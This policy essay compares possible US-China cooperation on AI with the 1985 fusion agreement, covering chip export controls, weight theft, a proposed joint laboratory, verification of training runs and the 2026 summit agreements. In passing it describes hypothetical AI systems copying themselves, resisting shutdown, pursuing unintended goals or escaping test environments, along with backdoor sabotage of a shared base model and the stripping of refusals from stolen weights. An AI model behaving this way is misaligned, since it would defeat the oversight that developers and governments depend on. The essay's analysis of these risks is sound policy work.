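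Seven months is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the American lead, though it covers only models that outsiders can test. The cryptographic weaknesses came from unreleased American models, so the lead may be longer, but Chinese companies may also be holding models back.

The United States and China are close enough in AI to learn from each other, as the American and Soviet fusion programmes were. The Stanford report credits the United States with 50 notable models and China with 30, but China produced more research papers overall and 41 percent of the top ones. The Soviet Union likewise had excellent theorists but too few good computers. Americans had to visit Soviet laboratories to learn about the work there, whereas American AI companies can read Chinese papers and download many Chinese models without offering anything in return.

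### Chips as the main restriction

American export controls now target the computing power behind frontier models. The Commerce Department has expanded them intermittently since October 2022, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, an advanced chip made by the American company Nvidia. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

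Then, on 19 November, a much stricter rule took effect. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres outside China, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule would stop them from getting around the existing limits in this way. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 rates at about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

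12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials consider them likely smuggling routes. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

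COCOM also restricted computers, but fusion scientists could share results without sharing the machines. The Chinese members of a joint frontier AI project, however, would need large amounts of computing power, which the November rule is meant to deny them.

### Who knows whom, and who owns what

American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' main foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues also describe long-standing commercial ties. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015, a team there introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks.

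This contact is broader than anything in fusion before 1985. But visiting fusion scientists dealt with the people who ran the rival programme, such as Velikhov on the Soviet side. An American professor who writes a paper with a colleague in Beijing usually cannot speak for a company that trains frontier models, and may know little about how it trains them.

The two governments have much less contact. AI was first on the agenda of a US–China summit in 2023, and officials held a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. New talks began only with the agreement of September 2026.

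In 1985 the governments that signed an agreement on fusion also paid for the laboratories that would carry it out. With AI, governments would have to persuade or compel private companies to carry out an agreement. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement that covered only today's best Chinese companies might soon leave out the leading ones.

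Governments still have power over privately owned AI companies. Washington decides who may buy the chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI consulted it closely before disclosing the cryptographic weaknesses. Beijing has considerable power over Chinese companies too. Governments could probably make their companies obey a limit or allow an inspection. It would be much harder to get competing companies to share their most valuable methods, since even American companies do not share theirs with each other.

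### A model can leave in one piece

Nothing in fusion resembles the ease of copying an AI model. Its weights are the numbers that training has set, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes for each, the weights come to

2.8 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 5.6 × 10¹² bytes,

or 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer the file in about 75 minutes. By contrast, a country that received the drawings for ITER's vacuum vessel would still have to learn how to bend and weld the steel.

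Someone who copies a model skips that stage. The copy is as capable as the original, and its new owner can train it further, for example to remove the refusals the developer built in. They still need hardware to run it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 40 of them just to hold K3's weights at this precision, and many more to serve a large number of users. Export controls can therefore limit how widely a rival uses a copied model, but 40 chips are easier to obtain than the tens of thousands needed to train one.

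The United States relies on companies to protect their model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of certain weights. That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the special export classification for weights, as Morrison Foerster notes.

Copying would also give partners less reason to stay in a joint project. Russia has stayed in ITER partly because no member can use the reactor alone and the others still need Russian parts. Partners that trained an AI model together could each take home a complete copy once it was finished. A member that then left would lose its share of the next model but keep the current one. The others would also struggle to check that it kept a promise of peaceful use, since it could run its copy for military purposes on its own computers.

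### Results that are hard to sort in advance

Fusion officials could separate sensitive work from harmless work before it began, by excluding inertial confinement and restricting hardware. AI developers often learn which results are dangerous only after producing them.

In cryptography, for example, Anthropic has published papers on one branch, lattice cryptography, while keeping secret the weaknesses it recently found in another. If Chinese researchers had been full partners in that work, they would probably have seen the weaknesses before anyone could decide to withhold them.

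The same skills also serve both attack and defence. Many of the attacks in the FBI notice used ARTEX, a framework the bureau had earlier described as a tool for autonomous penetration testing. Security teams do penetration testing to find holes in their own networks, so a model that is better at it can help defenders as well as attackers.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that even joint safety research could advance a rival's capabilities. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more likely to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but also makes it more useful and easier to sell. They also point out that testing a model's knowledge of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons requires information that governments keep secret.

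Developers can still separate some work, including methods for checking that others are keeping an agreement, so narrower projects are worth considering. A frontier model itself is not separable, because the abilities that let it write commercial software also help it write malicious code.

### The case that AI is more like fusion than it looks

The fears of 1985 were mostly wrong, and acting on them would have kept the Soviet Union out of fusion research. Today's officials may be making the same mistake about AI.

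The surviving objections from 1985 include no example of a weapon that the reactor would have improved, but two AI companies have now found real weaknesses in cryptography, and the FBI has described actual attacks. Joint fusion work also helped make China a stronger competitor, and joint work on AI could do the same much faster.

A better argument is that there is little left to protect. AI researchers publish widely, and companies let anyone download models. The best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If keeping a secret preserves a lead of only a few months, the leader gives up little by sharing it. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that rival AI teams will stay close behind whatever precautions the leader takes, citing the Soviet spies who got through even the security around the American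 atomic bomb.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. Epoch AI compares the average gap between open and closed models to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is a full upgrade. In cryptography, a company that finds a weakness four months before a rival can warn its own government and give defenders time to switch to another method. The leader would lose that time if it shared its models as it trained them. It would lose much less by sharing older results, but companies already publish many of those.

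The strongest argument for cooperation is the danger that people could lose control of a highly capable AI system, which would threaten both countries, whichever one built it. Some researchers fear that such a system might copy itself, resist being shut down or pursue goals its developers did not intend. Fusion never posed this kind of danger, because a failed tokamak damages its own walls.

The payoff example can include this danger. Let r be the amount by which joint work reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and L the loss to the leader if one happens. The leader should then share when

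C/2 + r × L > (p − ½) × M × d.

Suppose again that C is $100 billion and p is 60 percent, and that the prize is $1 trillion. Sharing saves the leader $50 billion but gives up $100 billion, so the leader would do better alone if there were no danger. If a catastrophe would cost the leader $100 trillion, however, sharing would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than 0.05 percentage points.

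But r could also be negative. A joint frontier project might have more talent and computing power and so reach dangerous capabilities sooner, before anyone knew how to control them. It might also slow development by ending the race. Fusion offers no precedent for judging which is more likely, because a faster reactor programme would not have been more dangerous.

The danger is therefore a good reason to cooperate on control, but a doubtful reason to build models together. In the early 1960s, the United States helped the Soviet Union control its nuclear weapons by sharing basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation. It could explain these early devices without revealing much about its bombs. Later safety technologies were more complex, and sharing them required each side to expose more sensitive information.

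### Warnings about nuclear analogies

Scholars have argued for years over whether nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it, along with the main criticisms. Most of the works deal with weapons, arms control or the IAEA. Fusion is unusual because it was a civilian research programme, so the criticisms apply to it differently.

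Critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons point out that a weapon has one purpose, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Comparing AI with fusion avoids part of this problem, because fusion research had both peaceful aims and some military uses. But a fusion reactor produces only heat, neutrons and the materials made with them, so officials could list the ways someone might misuse it, as Glaser and Goldston did. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model.

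Another criticism, which applies fully here, is that inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material but cannot easily find software. The IAEA could check a fusion plant for uranium because the plant has no reason to contain any. An inspector who found a large language model in a data centre would learn very little about its purpose. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review would instead control chips, which are physical objects made by few companies. They acknowledge that this works less well once someone has released or stolen a model's weights, a problem with no direct nuclear parallel.

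The critics also say that AI moves too fast for institutions patterned on nuclear ones, and ITER is an extreme example. Its members took 21 years to go from the Geneva statement to a signed treaty, which is 36 times the average gap of about seven months between American and Chinese AI models. If a joint AI organisation took as long to set up, its plans would be for models that were already obsolete when it opened.

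Finally, governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb. Reagan and Gorbachev did not need to fear fusion to cooperate on it. But AI lacks the conditions that favored cooperation on fusion, and the danger of losing control of AI can make up for them only if both the US and Chinese governments believe the danger is real.

Hatz defends the comparisons despite these differences, arguing that it is useful to learn that a policy which worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI, and that old proposals can make people consider options they would otherwise dismiss. That is a sensible standard for the fusion case, a single example that might have turned out differently under other leaders. It can show which circumstances helped in 1985, but not that cooperation is impossible without them.

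The Baruch Plan, one of the failures in Hatz's review, is especially relevant to chip controls. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead and rejected it. An American offer of joint AI research that left the chip controls in place would give China a similar reason to refuse.

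## What the United States and China could share in AI

The most ambitious proposal for cooperation between the United States and China on AI is a joint laboratory. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries build the world's best models together and divide the computing power to run them about equally. Other researchers suggest smaller projects, such as developing ways for each country to check the other's claims about AI. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents, but had not announced any joint research.

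### A joint laboratory

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue that an AI race is dangerous. If AI gave one country unassailable military power, the other could face annihilation in a war. A country that saw itself falling behind might therefore attack while it still could. Both would be safer if they obtained the most powerful systems at the same time.

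Goldstein and Salib considered disarmament but rejected it because they think neither the United States nor China would agree to it. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or hospitals. But frontier models have civilian as well as military uses, and Goldstein and Salib expect the civilian ones to matter more. A government that gave up such models would also give up faster science, new medicines and a great deal of wealth.

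One proposed alternative relies on software being easy to copy. If the leading country gives its rival a copy of its best model, the rival catches up immediately and the leader can still use the original. If both countries always did this, neither could gain a decisive military advantage from having the best AI. But each would suspect the other of keeping a better model secret.

The joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem, so it has to be the best in the world. As long as no other project can beat it, a country with its latest model knows it is not behind. Goldstein and Salib propose creating it by merging a leading company from each country, and suggest OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. The laboratory would offer the highest pay in the field, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it until it had more computing power than anyone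 else. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

The two countries would also split their inference compute, the computing power that runs a model after training, roughly equally. Sharing the model would not be enough to keep them equal, because a country with 1/10,000 as much inference compute could run only 1/10,000 as many copies.

Goldstein and Salib also expect a joint laboratory to be more careful. Companies in a race have a reason to spend less on keeping their systems under control, because they could lose the lead by being cautious.

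Goldstein and Salib end with the 1985 Geneva summit, where, they write, Reagan asked Gorbachev during a walk whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. They compare advanced AI to the aliens. They do not mention ITER, the fusion project that began at the same summit, which is a closer precedent for a shared laboratory but raises a problem for their case. Dividing the work among governments probably made ITER much slower, and its members could tolerate the delay because a late reactor is still useful. A joint AI laboratory that fell a year behind would no longer assure either country that it had the best model.

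### Secret projects and stolen models

The laboratory would make it easier to cheat. A government that wanted a secret lead could start from a copy of the joint model and knowledge of how the best researchers in both countries had trained it, so it would only have to add its own improvement.

A simple calculation shows how good the other side's detection would need to be. Let V be what honest membership is worth to a government, and G the extra value of a secret lead. If the other side discovers the secret project, with probability q, the cheating government loses both. Honesty is worth V and cheating is worth (1 − q)(V + G), so the government should stay honest when

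q > G ÷ (V + G).

If the secret lead is worth as much as membership, the other side must have a better than even chance of discovering the project. If the lead is worth nine times as much, the chance must be above 90 percent. Goldstein and Salib describe the prize as a chance to rule the world, which makes the value of the lead enormous. By their own reasoning, the two countries would need almost perfect detection, but Goldstein and Salib propose no inspections.

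They rely instead on the laboratory being too strong for any secret project to match. That might work if it employed most of the leading researchers in both countries and controlled most of the chips. But a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave out Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and many others. Governments ran nearly all fusion research in 1985 and could decide where it happened. With AI, Washington would have to bring every leading company into the laboratory or stop the rest from competing with it. Outsiders also cannot compare the laboratory's models with those a company has not released, such as the ones that found the recent weaknesses in cryptography.

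Theft between the two partners would matter less than it does now, because both would be entitled to the model. Goldstein and Salib even count leaks between American and Chinese researchers as an advantage. Theft by anyone else would be worse. A third country or a criminal group could try to steal the weights through either partner, and if it succeeded, it would have the most capable model in the world. Someone could also sabotage the base model by training a hidden flaw into it before both countries adapted it and came to depend on it.

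The equal split of computing power has the same drawback that Goldstein and Salib see in disarmament. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 80 percent of the two countries' inference compute and China has 20 percent. To equalize the shares, the United States would have to give China three-eighths of its chips, leave three-quarters idle, or wait for China to catch up. Hospitals, laboratories and paying customers use the same chips, so giving them up would greatly harm civilians.

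Unlike narrower proposals, this one addresses the problem that a country may not accept limits on AI if it expects its rival to get most of the benefits. But it lacks nearly everything that made fusion easy to share. If frontier AI eventually becomes too expensive for anyone but governments, as Goldstein and Salib suggest it might, the proposed laboratory would have one of ITER's advantages, but the risks of cheating and military use would remain.

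### Which research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues, who cite ITER, list sharing the huge costs of a strategic technology as only one reason for rivals to cooperate on it. Rivals may also face a danger that neither can manage alone, or want to make each other's behaviour more predictable. Sometimes the leader gives its rival a technology because the leader benefits when the rival uses it. These other reasons apply better to AI than cost-sharing does, since American companies have found the money to build models without China.

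They assessed four kinds of safety work by the harm that cooperation might do. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways, or help the rival more than one's own side. It could also reveal other national secrets. To study how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers would need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A partner could also use its access to cause damage.

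| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Greater gain for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if checks cover facts both sides already know | Possible when inspectors enter data centres | A hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable with a careful choice of topics | No direct access to AI systems, but countries may push standards that favour them |
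| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because the same tools have many uses | Less likely, because both sides can use it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible if partners share ways to get the best performance from a model | High for hacking, low for false or biased content | Depends on access to models and test systems |

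Bucknall and colleagues found verification methods and protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation. A verification method checks a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The developer already knows the answer, so checking it rarely improves the model. The two sides can also agree in advance on what an inspector may learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws, they suggest developing the verification tools publicly and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

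Protocols, or agreed written procedures, could cover how to assess a model's risks, what counts as an incident, or how to protect model weights from theft. Countries could agree on a general standard for protecting weights while each company kept its own defences confidential. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to shape international standards to their own advantage.

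Evaluations are harder to share because a good test can also show how to improve a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Sharing computers is more obviously risky because a partner could use them to train a dangerous system.

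Bucknall and colleagues assessed only the risks of cooperation and left its benefits to later research. A low-risk project may have little benefit. Working together on protocols, for example, is low-risk partly because the partners mostly write down what they already know. Working together on verification would be more useful, because methods for checking how developers use computing power are still at an early stage. Each government would also have more reason to trust a method its own engineers had helped design, as when American and Soviet technicians measured nuclear tests together in 1988.

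### How two rivals could check a training run

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision often used for training, and a developer might achieve 40 percent of that. A run of this size would take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 30,000 chips it would last about 97 days and use tens of megawatts of electricity. A data centre that large is hard to hide, though inspectors would still have to find out what its owners were doing with it.

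To check a declared run, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The developer would save a copy of the model at 1,000 points during training. The inspectors would then choose some of the intervals at random, train the model again from the saved copy with the declared data, and see whether they arrived at the next copy. If the developer had faked 5 percent of the intervals, repeating 45 of them would reveal this with a probability of

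1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90.

The inspectors would use less than 5 percent of the computing power of the original run.

The engineers would need the developer's weights and training data, which the developer wants to keep secret. They might work inside the developer's building, on computers that both governments had examined and that output only whether the copies matched. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so two runs may not match exactly even if nobody cheats, and the engineers would have to decide how much difference to allow.

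American and Chinese engineers could work on these problems together without showing each other how to build a better model. In that respect, the work resembles plasma physics in 1985. The work also has little commercial value, at least until a treaty creates demand for inspections.

The method works only for runs that a government declares. Inspectors would have to look for secret ones by other means, such as tracking chip sales and electricity use. The limit would also need regular revision, because better methods would let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

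### Locks for a rival's weapons

Countries have also shared safety technology without doing joint research. *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 study by political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how they did this with nuclear weapons. One of its examples is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a weapon from detonating until someone enters the correct code. A thief, or a soldier acting without orders, could not detonate a weapon they had without the code. The United States shared early designs of the lock with the Soviet Union.

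The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have the locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a nuclear war. Sharing them required much less cooperation than ITER did. The two countries did not need equal programmes, a common budget or a treaty, because the United States gained even if it received nothing in return. Ding argues that more complex safety technologies are harder to share because written instructions are not enough and engineers have to work together to pass on practical knowledge.

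An AI safety measure would be a good candidate for this kind of sharing if developers could explain it without revealing how their models work, and if it did not make a model more powerful, just as a lock does not make a bomb more destructive. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could share techniques that reliably stop an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval, provided they gave away no sensitive information. A procedure for cutting off an AI agent that has escaped from its test environment might also qualify. Many other safety methods are part of how developers train their models and would be closer to the complex nuclear technologies.

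Safer technology can also encourage people to take more risks. A government with better locks on its weapons might keep more of them ready to fire, and a company with better controls might release a model it would otherwise have held back. The American decision still made sense, because the Soviet Union already had thousands of weapons and was not going to give them up. The argument for sharing AI controls is similarly strong if China will build powerful models anyway.

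### What the governments agreed in September

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Officials had already discussed AI during trade talks, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

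The two governments published separate but almost identical texts, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promises the next exchange "by November", while China calls them the AI Dialogue and promises it "in November". President Donald Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", had proposed the new name. The Chinese text keeps "AI", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

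Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

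General advice on testing would be a protocol, which Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe to share. Actual tests for hacking ability would be much more sensitive. Bessent did not specify in his published remarks which he meant.

A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. If an American model escaped from a company's computers, telling China might help contain it but would also reveal what the model could do and where the company's security had failed. Without clear rules, officials on both sides would be tempted to wait until they knew more, and by then a warning might be too late to help.

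### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. New American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, announced three days earlier, took effect on the day of the meeting.

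The two governments gave different accounts of what the leaders had agreed on AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no such agreement. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The two countries also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

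Bessent described the scope of the promise inconsistently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said that both sides agreed no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow an AI system to choose targets by itself in a small operation.

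A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would also be hard to check. An observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer considered the decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (28 November 2026) that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. If China accepts Bessent's account, the promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

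Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese accounts report that the AI Dialogue met in Shenzhen. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article on what the talks should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month. It is unclear whether that round took place.

### How the agreements compare with the fusion item

| | Geneva fusion item, 1985 | AI agreement, September 2026 | Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 |
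|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One joint text | Two nearly identical texts | Separate accounts that differ |
| Commitment | Support for wide cooperation | Hold a dialogue and create an incident channel | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account |
| Staff and budget | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Follow-up | None promised | Another exchange by or in November | An action plan for relations in general |

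The text of the September AI agreement is more definite than the Geneva sentence on fusion, because Trump and Xi agreed to create two specific things and set a date for the next talks. But by 1985 fusion scientists already had a joint committee and the INTOR workshop. The AI agreement has no comparable joint programme to build on, so officials will have to create one.

The agreements also differ in subject. In 1985 the leaders encouraged scientists to work together towards an energy source. The AI agreement is about exchanging views and giving warnings, which would be useful but does not require American and Chinese engineers to develop anything together.

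AI was also one of the harder subjects for the United States and China in 2026. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip exports. He thought both governments might want to start with something relatively easy to show results and build trust, much as Reagan and Gorbachev had done with fusion, one of the easier subjects at Geneva.

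### Chinese proposals

Chinese leaders have spoken more warmly about joint work on AI than American leaders have. In talks with Trump at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should prevent misuse of AI together, according to Xinhua's report *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

More detailed ideas have appeared in Chinese media. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, suggested three subjects for the November talks. It said the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. Finally, it suggested bringing more countries into the discussion. A Chinese participant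 in the negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator also interviewed for the paper, suggested that his state could move first because cooperation might be slow at the federal level. California could set rules for the many AI companies based there, but it could not relax federal export controls or speak for the American military.

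In his Caixin article, Gilad Abiri wrote that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That is close to Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices, so it may be one of the easier places to start. According to Bucknall and colleagues, academics from China and Western countries at an unofficial meeting in Venice also identified verification research as a possible area for cooperation.

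*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the official news site China Economic Net, came closer to the spirit of ITER. It called for joint research in the public interest, better risk assessment and common global rules, but did not name a research problem, an institution or a source of funding. It also argued that technology and trade barriers make innovation more expensive.

China has an obvious interest in that argument. It is behind in frontier AI and has trouble buying advanced chips, so it would gain a lot from open cooperation. On 16 November a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive groups (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Velikhov likewise wanted a joint reactor partly because it would help the Soviet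 fusion programme, but the project was still worthwhile for the other members.

### American objections

Trump has been ambivalent about working with China on AI. At the Shenzhen meeting he named "super intelligence", along with farm goods and energy, as a field for closer cooperation, according to a longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026). But when he and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 2 October The Star reported that he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

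Bessent supports the talks but not shared development. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He also defended the chip restrictions and thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. In his view, the promise about military decisions was separate from that competition.

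These are good reasons to oppose a joint laboratory, which would end the American lead by design and, by splitting computing power equally, require the United States to reverse its current chip policy. They are much weaker reasons to oppose an incident channel or research on verification. A Chinese engineer who helped design a way to count chips in a data centre would learn little about how to train a better model.

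Verification could still threaten the American lead indirectly. Governments would use it to enforce limits on AI, and a limit on the largest training runs would probably affect American companies first. An official who opposes any such limit therefore has a reason to oppose research that would make one enforceable. The seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986 faced a similar problem, because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons whether or not a ban could be monitored.

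Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent said he was approaching that meeting with "a very realistic point of view".
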